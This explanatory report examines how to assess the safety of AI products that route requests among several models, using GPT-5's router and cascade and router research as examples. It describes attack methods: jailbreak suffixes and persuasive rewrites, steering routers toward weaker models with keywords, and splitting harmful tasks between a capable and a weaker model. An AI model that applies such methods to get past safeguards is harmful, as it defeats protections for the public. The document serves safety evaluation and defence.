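# Safety assessment of AI products that route requests among several models

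## How one product answers with several models

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to reply to whatever a user types. Some AI products use one model, but many use several behind a single text box. A component called the router decides which model answers each request, usually before any model starts writing. A routed system is any product in which a router or similar mechanism chooses among two or more models. The models differ in price, speed, and how well they handle hard problems. They also differ in how often they give answers they should have withheld, so the results of a safety test on one model may not hold for the whole product.

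### One request in ChatGPT, August 2025

The GPT-5 that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in August 2025 was a set of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it, lists a fast model, gpt-5-main, for most questions and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. A reasoning model generates a long chain of intermediate text before it replies, which takes time and computing power.

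Suppose a user pastes in a tenancy agreement and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent in March. The router chooses between two models based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools needed to answer it (such as web browsing) and the user's explicit intent. OpenAI uses "explicit intent" to refer to the user's wording. For example, adding "think hard about this" gives the router a reason to pick the reasoning model. If the user then asks for a synonym of "premises", the other model may answer.

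Once a user reaches ChatGPT's usage limits, a smaller "mini" version of each model handles the remaining requests. The same question about the rent could then go to gpt-5-main-mini or gpt-5-thinking-mini, so four models in all might answer it. There was also gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that runs gpt-5-thinking with extra computing in parallel.

OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals from live use: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were measurably correct. The rent question could therefore go to the fast model one month and to the reasoning model the next, with no change to either model. The signals OpenAI listed all concern whether an answer was good, not whether it was safe. OpenAI planned to merge the models into one "in the near future", and has since changed ChatGPT's routing.

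Many users reacted badly to GPT-5's router. Goldman reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Fortune, 2025) that many had thought GPT-5 was a single model. They disliked losing control over which model they got, and some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented the router as a fix for the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess". Within days OpenAI brought back the earlier model GPT-4o for pro users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed buggy routing.

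Routing was probably not the only reason for the complaints. Some people missed older models that they had treated as friends or therapists, and William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that users were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Jiaxuan You, who studies routing at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suspected but could not confirm that ChatGPT sometimes split one query among several models and combined their answers even when they contradicted each other. Falcon also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could rule out that GPT-4 had a router. This makes such products awkward to test, because the chat window does not show how many models are in use.

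### Four reasons for switching models

GPT-5 switched models when a request looked hard or a user had reached a usage limit. Other products switch when a first answer looks unreliable or a request looks dangerous.

| Reason for the switch | What triggers it | Where the request goes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted difficulty | The router's estimate, before any model answers | To a stronger model if it looks hard, a weaker one if it looks easy | One reply, with or without the model's name |
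| Low confidence in a first answer (a cascade) | A test of the cheap model's answer | To a stronger model | The accepted answer, sometimes after a longer wait |
| Usage limit | A count of requests or of money spent | Usually to a weaker model | A notice, if the developer provides one |
| Safety flag | A safety classifier, a separate AI system that looks for risky content | To whichever model the developer thinks safer, often a weaker one | A notice, if the developer provides one |

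*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) distinguishes routing, which selects one model before any answer is generated, from cascading, which queries models in sequence and uses signals from each answer to decide whether to accept it or escalate to the next model. A cascade therefore sends every request to the cheap model first, including dangerous ones, and returns that model's answer if it passes the check. If the check looks only for correctness, a correct answer to a question about making a weapon will pass.

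A usage limit can trigger a switch between models regardless of what the user asked, and the company that sets the limit may not have built any of the models. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a gateway through which businesses reach models from many providers. A business can set a quota of requests or spending there, and the gateway switches to a fallback model when traffic exceeds it. The business chooses the fallback, so it is usually weaker only for economic reasons.

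When a request is flagged for safety, switching models is itself the safeguard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, sends flagged requests to a less capable model. The rationale for such a design is that a less capable model can give less help with dangerous tasks. But a developer might reasonably prefer the model that refuses most reliably, which can be the more capable one.

These mechanisms all work without the user knowing about them, so whether to tell the user is a separate decision. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-5 design doesn't mention notifying users when the router chooses a model or when the product switches to a mini model. Some users want to be told. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, Eisele (2026) welcomes the convenience of an "automatic" option in a coding assistant's model menu, but says a developer stuck on a bug wants to see and influence the choice.

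### How a cascade works

Most of the early research aimed to save money. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that the prices of commercial models differed by up to a factor of a hundred, and built a cascade to take advantage of the difference. One of their test tasks was to tell from a financial headline which way the price of gold was heading.

1. GPT-J, a small and cheap model, answered first. A still smaller scoring model read the question and the answer and gave the pair a reliability score between 0 and 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade returned GPT-J's answer and stopped.
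2. Otherwise the question went to J1-L, a somewhat larger model. This time a score above 0.37 was enough.
3. If J1-L also fell short, GPT-4, the expensive model, gave the final answer.

An optimiser chose the order of the models and both thresholds to get the most accuracy out of a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost. J1-L's threshold was lower than GPT-J's, so the system could return an answer from J1-L with a score that would have ruled out an answer from GPT-J. The thresholds are the values that worked best within that budget, not a standard of trustworthiness.

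The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4, its strongest model, because models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right. Chen and colleagues also report savings of up to 98%, a figure that later work often repeats. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that the two figures do not conflict because they apply to different settings of the system.

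A reliability score is only one way to test a first answer. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes AutoMix, in which a model checks its own work, and Agreement-Based Cascading, which escalates according to whether several responses agree. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that the bill for a cascade includes every model it calls. Answering a hard question this way can therefore cost more than asking the strong model first.

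### How a router learns to choose

A router avoids the double payment by predicting, from the request alone, how much the strong model would help. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained several routers of this kind. Each one takes a request *q* and estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. The operator then sets a threshold α between 0 and 1, and the rule is:

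- if P(strong wins | *q*) ≥ α, the strong model answers;
- if P(strong wins | *q*) < α, the weak model answers.

With α at 0.7, a request goes to the weak model even if the router estimates a 0.55 probability that the strong model would give the better answer. The operator has decided that the likely improvement is not worth the price. Raising α saves money but lowers the quality of the answers.

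The estimates came mainly from about 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Each pair of models had too few votes to learn from, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten ranked tiers, treated the top two as "strong" and the third as "weak", and pooled the votes. They kept the questions and the winners but discarded the answers, so the routers learned which kinds of question favour strong models from the questions and results alone.

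To judge a router, they asked how much of the quality gap between the two models it recovers:

gap recovered = (router's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 on a test, the strong one 80 and the routed pair 70, the router has recovered half the gap. In one example, with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one, a router recovered half the gap by sending only about 37% of requests to GPT-4. Random routing would have had to send 50%. On public benchmarks, the best routers cut costs by more than half without a loss of quality, and they kept working when paired with models that were not used in their training.

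All of this is sensible engineering, but the rule doesn't account for harm. If an operator raises α from 0.5 to 0.7 to save money, some traffic moves from the strong model to the weak one. Each model's safety scores stay the same, but the product's rate of unsafe answers may rise or fall. The research literature has much the same focus. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, sorts the field into six families of method, none of which is routing by danger: routing by difficulty, by human preference, by clusters of similar queries, by reinforcement learning, by model uncertainty, and cascading.

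### Routing in 2026

By mid-2026 automatic model selection had become an ordinary feature of programming tools. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely lists "Auto" modes in the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot, along with about a dozen other routers and gateways, and says a leading model costs 10 to 20 times as much as a cheap, average one. Vendors claim savings of 20 to 30%, less than the early papers did. Some of these products rely on others. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, offers an automatic router that runs on technology from another company, Not Diamond. A business that uses it may have one company choosing among models that several others built.

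A current router can choose a model using little information, as Cloudflare's does. Chen and Lu set out the plan for it in August 2026 in *Unifying Workers AI and AI Gateway into a single AI control plane*. A classifier predicts from the prompt the kind of task, its complexity and how much the context matters, and a simple scoring rule then picks a model from a curated pool. Cloudflare announced the product on 30 September 2026 in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* and said it aimed to balance expected quality against cost.

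The released classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. The stakes score comes closest to a safety signal, but it presumably reflects how expensive a mistake would be rather than how dangerous the request is. InfoQ also reports that practitioners doubt whether the stakes score stays reliable over long sessions in which a model works through a task in many steps.

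Since 4 November 2026, Cloudflare's customers have also been able to put a pool of models behind a single name they choose. Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes* (2026) gives the example "custom/support-fast". The application calls that name, and the operator can change the models behind it without editing the application. Someone reading the application's code will see what looks like a model's name but can't tell from it which model answers.

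### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation usually gives a model a fixed set of requests and counts the bad answers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and had other models grade the replies. It reported the share of replies that did not break the policy as a score named "not_unsafe", so the failure rate is one minus that score. Another test put such requests inside known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce content that its safeguards should withhold.

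On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 and gpt-5-main scored 0.934. These scores correspond to failure rates of 0.5% and 6.6%, a thirteenfold difference between two models used in the same product, ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own failure rate depends on how often the router sends these prompts to each model, which testing either model alone cannot show. The rate would be 6.6% if they all went to gpt-5-main, the fast model, and 0.5% if they all went to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model. After users reach a usage limit, the mini models answer instead, and their failure rates could fall outside that range.

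The reasoning model is the safer of the two on this test. But OpenAI also chose, as a precaution, to treat gpt-5-thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A model that refuses more reliably can still do more damage when it fails, so a claim that one of them is safer has to specify the harm.

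## Stating what the risk claim covers

A safety claim should specify whose requests and which models it covers, as well as the harm. A developer who says a product rarely gives advice on non-violent crime might mean that few of the requests people actually send get such advice, or that even the worst model in the product rarely gives it. The developer might also mean that people rarely get the advice even when they are trying to and have some influence over which model replies. The same product can do well on one of these and badly on another.

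### Three claims and their formulas

For a request x and a model m, the formulas use f(m, x), the probability that m's answer to x is unsafe, and p(m | x), the probability that the product gives x to m. They cover every reachable model, meaning any model that can end up answering a user, including the mini models that take over at a usage limit.

The traffic average is the failure rate that users run into in practice:

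traffic average = average over requests x of [ sum over models m of p(m | x) × f(m, x) ]

To measure the average rate of unsafe answers, the requests have to come from real use or closely imitate it. This average is the right figure for comparing two settings of a router, for predicting how many bad answers a moderation team will face next month, and for assessing harms that build up over millions of ordinary conversations, such as slightly wrong medical advice. It goes out of date whenever the developer retrains the router, as OpenAI did continuously with GPT-5's. It also depends on which requests are counted. If a product fails on 6% of jailbreak attempts and one request in 10,000 is such an attempt, jailbreaks produce six unsafe answers per million requests, which sounds much safer than 6% although both figures are correct.

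The worst-model rate leaves the router out:

worst-model rate = the largest, over models m, of [ average over x of f(m, x) ]

To find the worst-case failure rate, a tester runs the same requests through every reachable model and reports the highest failure rate. This takes no traffic data, and the result stays valid when the developer adjusts the router, as long as the set of models stays the same. The measure is useful for deciding whether to release a product whose router will keep changing, and for business customers who can't see how requests are distributed. Its drawback is that a product can be rated poorly because of a mini model that may answer one request in a thousand.

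The last claim is about an attacker who chooses the route:

attack success rate = the largest, over strategies s, of P(s gets the forbidden result within N messages)

A strategy is a rule for choosing the next message based on all the replies so far. It can include steering, which means wording a request so that the router picks the model the attacker wants. The claim about N tries is the one to make for harms where one success is enough, such as help with a weapon, and it has to specify N. If tries are independent, ten tries succeed at least once about 49% of the time when each has a 6.6% chance, and about 5% of the time when each has a 0.5% chance. Real tries are not independent, but their number still matters. Nobody can search every strategy, so testers report the best attack they found, and the true rate is at least that high.

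### The three claims applied to GPT-5

The table shows failure rates calculated from OpenAI's published jailbreak scores. It also gives an average weighted by traffic, assuming that 90% of jailbreak prompts go to gpt-5-main, the fast model.

| Type of prompt | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | Average with 90% to gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
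| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

For non-violent crime, the weighted average is 0.9 × 6.6% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 5.99%. The 90% share for gpt-5-main is an assumption. It is plausible because OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the model that answers most questions. But jailbreak prompts are often long and strange, so the router might treat them as hard and send fewer of them to gpt-5-main. If half went to gpt-5-main, the average would be about 3.6%, and if a tenth did, it would be 1.1%.

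Excluding the mini models, the worst-model rate is 6.6% whatever share of requests each model receives. A user who can steer every request to gpt-5-main also succeeds on 6.6% of prompts. A user who tries each prompt once on both models succeeds on between 6.6% and 7.1%, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap.

Steering hardly matters at the assumed 90% share, because most of the traffic already goes to the model an attacker would choose. At a 10% share, steering would raise the failure rate sixfold, from 1.1% to 6.6%. So steering can cause the largest increases in products with the lowest average failure rates.

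A true statement about one of these models can mislead people about the product. OpenAI also tested the two predecessors, the reasoning model o3 and the faster GPT-4o, which failed on 1.5% and 6.3% of the non-violent crime prompts. The reasoning model's failure rate fell by two thirds between generations. But if nine in ten prompts went to the fast model in both generations, the product's average failure rate would have gone from 5.8% to 6.0%. That difference is too small to mean much, and OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as close to parity with GPT-4o. A user who read only about the reasoning model would expect a large improvement that most prompts would not get.

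### Why weighting by traffic gives the wrong average

The 6.0% figure comes from multiplying each model's average failure rate by its share of the traffic. This method assumes that the prompts a model receives are no more likely to make it fail than the prompts it doesn't receive. That assumption is questionable because the router sorts prompts among the models.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 harmful prompts, 500 are short and 500 are long. The weak model fails on 10% of the short prompts and 2% of the long ones. The strong model fails on 1% of each.

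- If the router sends the short prompts to the weak model, the weak model fails on 50 and the strong model on 5. The product's failure rate is 5.5%.
- If the router sends the long prompts to the weak model, the weak model fails on 10 and the strong model on 5. The failure rate is 1.5%.

The shortcut weights each model's average over all the prompts by its share of the traffic. The weak model's average is 6%, the strong model's is 1%, and each model gets half the traffic, so the weighted average is 3.5% for both routers. This is two percentage points too low for one router and two too high for the other, and the per-model averages don't show which router has which error.

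The missing term is a covariance:

traffic average = sum over m of [ share of m × average failure rate of m ] + sum over m of [ covariance of p(m | x) and f(m, x) ]

The covariance is positive when the router tends to send a model the prompts it handles badly, and negative when the router tends to send it the prompts it handles well. The covariance is zero if the router picks at random, or if the model fails equally often on every prompt, as the strong model does here.

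A product can even fail more often than every model in it. Suppose the strong model instead fails on none of the short prompts and 8% of the long ones, an average of 4%. A router that sends short prompts to the weak model and long ones to the strong model then produces 50 failures on short prompts and 40 on long ones, or 9% of the 1,000 prompts, although neither model fails on more than 6% of the full set. The upper bound on the product's average failure rate is the average over prompts of the highest failure rate that any model has on each prompt, and calculating it requires results for each prompt.

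For GPT-5 this allows a wide range of failure rates. If we make the simplifying assumption that each model either always or never fails on a given prompt, the published averages and a 90% share for gpt-5-main are compatible with any overall rate from 0% to 7.1%. The rate is 0% if the router sends every prompt to a model that handles it, and 7.1% if it sends prompts to a model that fails on them whenever there is one. Neither extreme is likely. But a router that sorts by difficulty will tend to send simple-looking requests to the fast model, and if those are the ones on which the fast model fails, 6.0% is too low. OpenAI could find the actual rate by running the test through the router and recording which model answered each prompt.

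### The strongest model and the least safe one

A claim about dangerous capability concerns what the product can do for a user it doesn't refuse, whereas the discussion so far has concerned how often it gives an answer it should withhold. A user who wants help with a difficult and dangerous task needs only one model that is good enough. The claim therefore depends on the reachable model that is strongest in that field, and a reassuring result for a weaker model adds almost nothing.

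Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI aims to measure the most an attacker could extract from a model, so it tests with the highest-capability settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best available supporting software. For GPT-5, OpenAI ran biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because the extra parallel computing can raise scores. It did not repeat the refusal tests on that setting because it judged the results for gpt-5-thinking to be a close enough proxy.

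A claim about refusals depends on the model that most often gives unsafe answers, which is often not the most capable one. With the failure rates above, the strong model answers unsafely 0.5% of the time and the weak model 6.6%. As an invented example, an unsafe answer might be good enough to make some dangerous project succeed 60% of the time if it comes from the strong model and 2% if it comes from the weak one. The chance that a request leads to a success is then 0.5% × 60% = 0.3% with the strong model and 6.6% × 2% ≈ 0.13% with the weak one. The strong model is therefore more than twice as dangerous, even though it gives unsafe answers about a thirteenth as often.

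For hateful messages, the weak model would instead pose the greater risk, because it is worse at refusing. Almost any model can write such a message, so the strong model's extra ability adds little. A developer who wants to make both kinds of claim about a product may need to focus its most thorough testing on a different model for each.

### Harm that takes two models

Assessing only the worst single model can miss most of the risk, because people can combine models to do harm, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Many harmful tasks consist of a hard part that looks harmless and an easy part that looks harmful. A capable model will do the hard part because there is nothing in it to refuse, and a weaker model that refuses less can do the rest. The capable model never gives an unsafe answer, so its failure rate may be zero even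 though it helped with the harmful task.

They formalised the attack as a game. The attacker has a set of models and a test r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o is what the attacker wanted. At each turn, the attacker looks at the full record of earlier models, prompts and outputs, picks a model and a prompt, and receives an output. The attacker wins as soon as r(o) = 1 and loses after N failed turns. If the set contains only one model, the game is an ordinary misuse test. If it contains several, the game measures nearly the same thing as the attack success rate defined above, except that the attacker picks the model directly instead of having to get a router to select it.

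In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the most capable model they used, succeeded on none because it refused. Llama 2 70B-chat, a weaker open-source model, usually complied but wasn't capable enough, and succeeded on 2%. When the researchers split each task between the two models, the success rate was 43%. When they split the tasks the same way but gave both parts to the weaker model, it was only about 3%, so most of the gain came from using two models and not from splitting the work.

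The gain from pairing varied a lot with the weaker model, and was largest when that model could finish the task but not start it. Llama 2 13B-chat reached a success rate of only 4% even with Claude 3 Opus, presumably because it could not do its part of the task. Mixtral 8x7B already succeeded on 25% of the tasks by itself, and its best pairing raised that to only 31%.

The exact numbers may be unreliable because GPT-4 judged whether each attempt had worked and Claude 3 Opus had helped write the tasks. Jones and colleagues argued that a jump from 3% to 43% was too big for grading errors to explain, which seems right. The models are now old, so the 43% figure can't be used to estimate the rate for any current product. The pattern is more likely to hold for newer models. The success rate generally rose with the quality of each of the two models being combined, so Jones and colleagues expected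 the problem to grow.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a routed system. The weak models in the experiments were open-source models from a separate organisation, often with lighter safety training. In a product like ChatGPT, the same developer has trained the weaker models to refuse too, so a pair of models from within the product should be harder to exploit. However, a product that switches models within a conversation can automatically pass the first model's work to the second. An attacker can also take an answer from the product and complete the task with an outside model, which no router can prevent.

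A claim about attackers should therefore cover combinations of the product's own models and state whether it also covers combinations with outside models. Four reachable models make six pairs. Jones and colleagues recommended that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, because any new release could supply a capability that an attacker lacked. Developers should also retest when they add a model to a router's pool, because a model that passes all its own tests can still make the product less safe.

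### Whether the rules apply to models or products

A developer's own policies and the law determine some of the claims it has to support. Both mostly address individual models, with some attention to how people will use them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a dangerous capability level that OpenAI's existing safety analysis doesn't address. A deployment can be a whole product, but a capability level normally describes a model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

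It is hard to say what counts as an update to a routed system. The framework includes significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if the earlier analysis no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and adding major features. They do not include retraining a router, although this can change who gets answers from the most capable model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

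The framework also covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so GPT-5's 6.6% failure rate on ordinary non-violent crime would fall outside it however the router behaved. Some of the wording may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

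Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), Anthropic collects evidence on each model separately but frames some of its conclusions around products. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, so the report also covers any publicly available model that takes over flagged requests from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic describes the test results and safeguards for each model.

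For chemical and biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither "product surfaces" nor stolen model weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The part about product surfaces concerns attackers and the whole product, so it should cover the router and any fallback. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

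The policy doesn't specify how to combine results for separate models into a conclusion about a product. It also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if the company justifies the grouping. If "similar" means similar in capability, this could hide large differences in what the models refuse.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models "and not AI systems". But under the same paragraph, those providers should take account of the system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing power available in use, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, because these can affect whether safeguards work. A router is system architecture on any ordinary reading, so the paragraph brings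 it into the assessment of a model. The paragraph doesn't specify whether the assessment should describe average traffic, the worst model or an attacker's best route.

Signatories must also review their safety framework if they have reason to think it has become materially less adequate, for instance because safeguards have become much less effective. A router update that moved dangerous requests to a model with weaker refusals would seem to qualify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. One product can contain models released before and after that cutoff, as ChatGPT did when it offered GPT-4o alongside GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025.

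California's law is the most closely tied to models. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The list of required contents includes nothing about routers or the share of requests that each model answers.

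This fits badly with a claim about refusals. The least safe model in a product may be a small one below the computing threshold, so the law would require no report on it. A new router also might not count as a modification of any model. However, the law requires large developers to describe how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, and a developer could choose to include routing changes.

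The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. The text doesn't settle whether a capable model contributes materially when it does only the harmless-looking part of a task and another model does the rest. There is a good argument that it does when that part raises the success rate from 3% to 43%.

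OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices line up with the California law and the European code. It too covers models, but OpenAI argues that some risks, such as the use of AI in influence operations, are better handled by monitoring the deployed system than by testing a model before release. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. One sensible condition to list would be that the router starts sending the model different requests.

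A company that only routes requests among other companies' models may have no duties under the California law. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The routing company decides which model answers a dangerous request, but it has not trained any of them.

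## Testing every model that can answer

The evidence for any safety claim a developer makes starts with a list of every model that can answer a request. A tester runs the same harmful requests on each model, then sends them through the router and records which model it picks for each one. These steps are not difficult for the company that runs the product, but skipping one can hide most of the risk.

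### Drawing up the list

Some models answer only in unusual circumstances, so trying out the product isn't enough to find them. For example, someone who uses ChatGPT for an afternoon without reaching a usage limit won't get an answer from a mini model. For GPT-5 in August 2025, the list of models that could answer would have looked roughly like this. The last column shows where OpenAI said it ran its automated monitor for dangerous biology.

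| Model | How a request gets there | Published refusal results | Biology monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | The router, for most questions | Yes | Not stated |
| gpt-5-thinking | The router, for harder questions | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-5-main-mini | A usage limit | Yes, in an appendix | Not stated |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | A usage limit | Yes, in an appendix | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | A setting in ChatGPT | No, OpenAI relied on gpt-5-thinking's | Yes |
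| GPT-4o | The user's choice, once OpenAI brought it back | Yes, for comparison | Not stated |

When a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged for safety, another model receives it, so the list of models to test has to include that one. OpenAI described no such switch for GPT-5. A developer should also list any model that takes over during an outage, and a business that uses a gateway should add the fallback model it has chosen.

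The list should also record each model's settings, because they can change how safe it is. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models at 12 limits on answer length. Qwen3-Coder-30B did best on ordinary tasks with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but best on security tests with a limit of 120. A safe answer to a harmful request is often a short refusal, so a higher limit doesn't help.

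A developer can publish some results for every model and still test some models harder than others. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, and OpenAI directed that work at the risks of gpt-5-thinking. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, also worked on gpt-5-thinking. This priority makes sense for bioweapons, where the most capable model matters most, but it makes less sense for ordinary crime, because gpt-5-main answered most questions and failed more often on the published jailbreak tests. Some of the testing took place inside ChatGPT, including a two-week attack by two outside groups on its connections to other services.

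### Running the tests

With the list in hand, the procedure has four steps.

1. Send every request directly to every model, bypassing the router. Give each model the instructions, tools and length limit it has in the product, and repeat each request several times because the replies vary.
2. Grade all the answers in the same way.
3. Send the same requests through the router and log which model it picks. Do this again with an account that has reached its usage limit.
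4. Match the two sets of records request by request.

The matching avoids the error of multiplying each model's average by its share of the traffic. It also gives the worst-model rate and the upper bound on the product's failure rate from the same data. A thousand requests, six models and five repeats make 30,000 answers, which is a lot to grade by hand but routine for an automated grader. Logging the router's choices takes less work. If the router decides before any model answers, the tester can record its choices without generating answers.

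Testing single requests is not enough for a product that holds conversations. According to *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), existing routers treat each query in isolation. A user who spreads a harmful request over five messages may therefore get five separate routing decisions, none based on the whole request. The log should record which model answered each turn.

### Where routers send harmful requests

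The clearest evidence that the third step matters comes from *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026; first released in April 2025). They built a benchmark, DSC ("Diverse, Simple, and Categorized"), to test whether routers respond to how hard a question is or just to what kind of question it is. It covers coding, maths, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions, and privacy and safety tests, and many of the questions are deliberately easy.

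For the safety test, Kassem and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and had a router from RouteLLM choose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model. They tried the requests in plain form and with two kinds of jailbreak. One adds a string of characters that an optimisation program has found to weaken refusals, and the other rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal.

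The router sent 48 of the 50 plain requests to Mistral-7B, though a chart in the same paper shows 98%, which would be 49. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to all the requests in every setting, as judged by another language model. GPT-4o refused all the plain requests and all those with the added string, but gave harmful answers to 60% of the persuasive versions.

The routed pair would have failed on about 96% of the plain requests, but testing only GPT-4o, one of its two models, would have shown no failures on them. For the persuasive versions, sending every request to GPT-4o would only have lowered the failure rate to 60%.

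The choice of router made a large difference. A second RouteLLM router sent 92% of the plain requests to the weak model and a third sent 52%, about the same as tossing a coin. With these two models, the product would therefore have failed on 96%, 92% or 52% of plain requests, depending on the router. All three routers used their default thresholds. Kassem and colleagues varied the threshold only on ordinary questions, so it isn't clear how much a more expensive setting would have helped.

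Kassem and colleagues also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses rent models. One chose between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and sent 69.3% of the plain harmful requests to the larger. The other chose between two Claude models and sent only 10% to the stronger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending the other 90% to the smaller Claude model did no harm if that model also refused them, but the researchers did not report how often these models gave harmful answers.

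### Why a harmful request can look easy

A RouteLLM router predicts only which model's answer people would prefer, not which is safer. Explaining how to commit mail fraud, one of the requests in the benchmark, takes no special ability, so a small model may explain it about as well as a large one, leaving no reason to pay for the large one. The votes used to train the router could make this worse. If the strong model refused and the weak one complied, some voters probably preferred the weak model's answer, and the router would have learned to send such requests to the weak model.

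Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. The main router sent GPT-4o all of the simple arithmetic questions, some as easy as 15 − 62, and 99.8% of the easy programming problems. Kassem and colleagues concluded that the routers go by category, sending maths and code to the strong model and harmful requests to the weak one. When they added maths or coding keywords to other kinds of request, the router changed its choice 98% of the time on average, which also matters for deliberate manipulation.

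It is less clear where the router learned this about harmful requests. Kassem and colleagues searched its training data for the examples most similar to each test request, and found close matches for 45 of the 48 that went to the weak model. They suggested a possible "backdoor attack", in which someone plants examples to influence the router, but they gave no evidence of one, and ordinary votes could have had the same effect. In the 2025 version, they also wrote that training examples resembling AdvBench mostly favoured the strong model, which should have led the router to do the opposite of what it did. The conference version leaves that passage out. A developer can measure where a router sends harmful requests without knowing why it sends them there.

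These models are old: Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. The 100% success rate on plain harmful requests mostly reflects how rarely Mistral-7B refused. GPT-5's fast model failed on 2% to 7% of jailbreak prompts, depending on the category, so the same routing mistake would do much less damage in GPT-5.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* reports the finding without rerunning the experiment, and *RerouteGuard* (2026) covers attackers who manipulate the router, which is a different problem. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, note that Kassem and colleagues did not release results for each request, so outsiders can't reanalyse them.

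### Routers trained to take safety into account

If the trouble is that routers ignore harm, an obvious remedy is to train them on it. Zhang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with a router called SCRouter. It makes separate predictions of how useful and how secure each model's answer would be, where "secure" covers refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions, along with tests of bias, privacy and ethics. A small classifier estimates the probability *w* that a request is security-sensitive, and the router combines the predictions:

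predicted quality = (1 − *w*) × usefulness + *w* × security

It then weighs this quality against cost. For a recipe, *w* should be close to 0, so the router picks the most useful model for the money. For a request about poisons, *w* should be close to 1, so usefulness hardly affects the choice.

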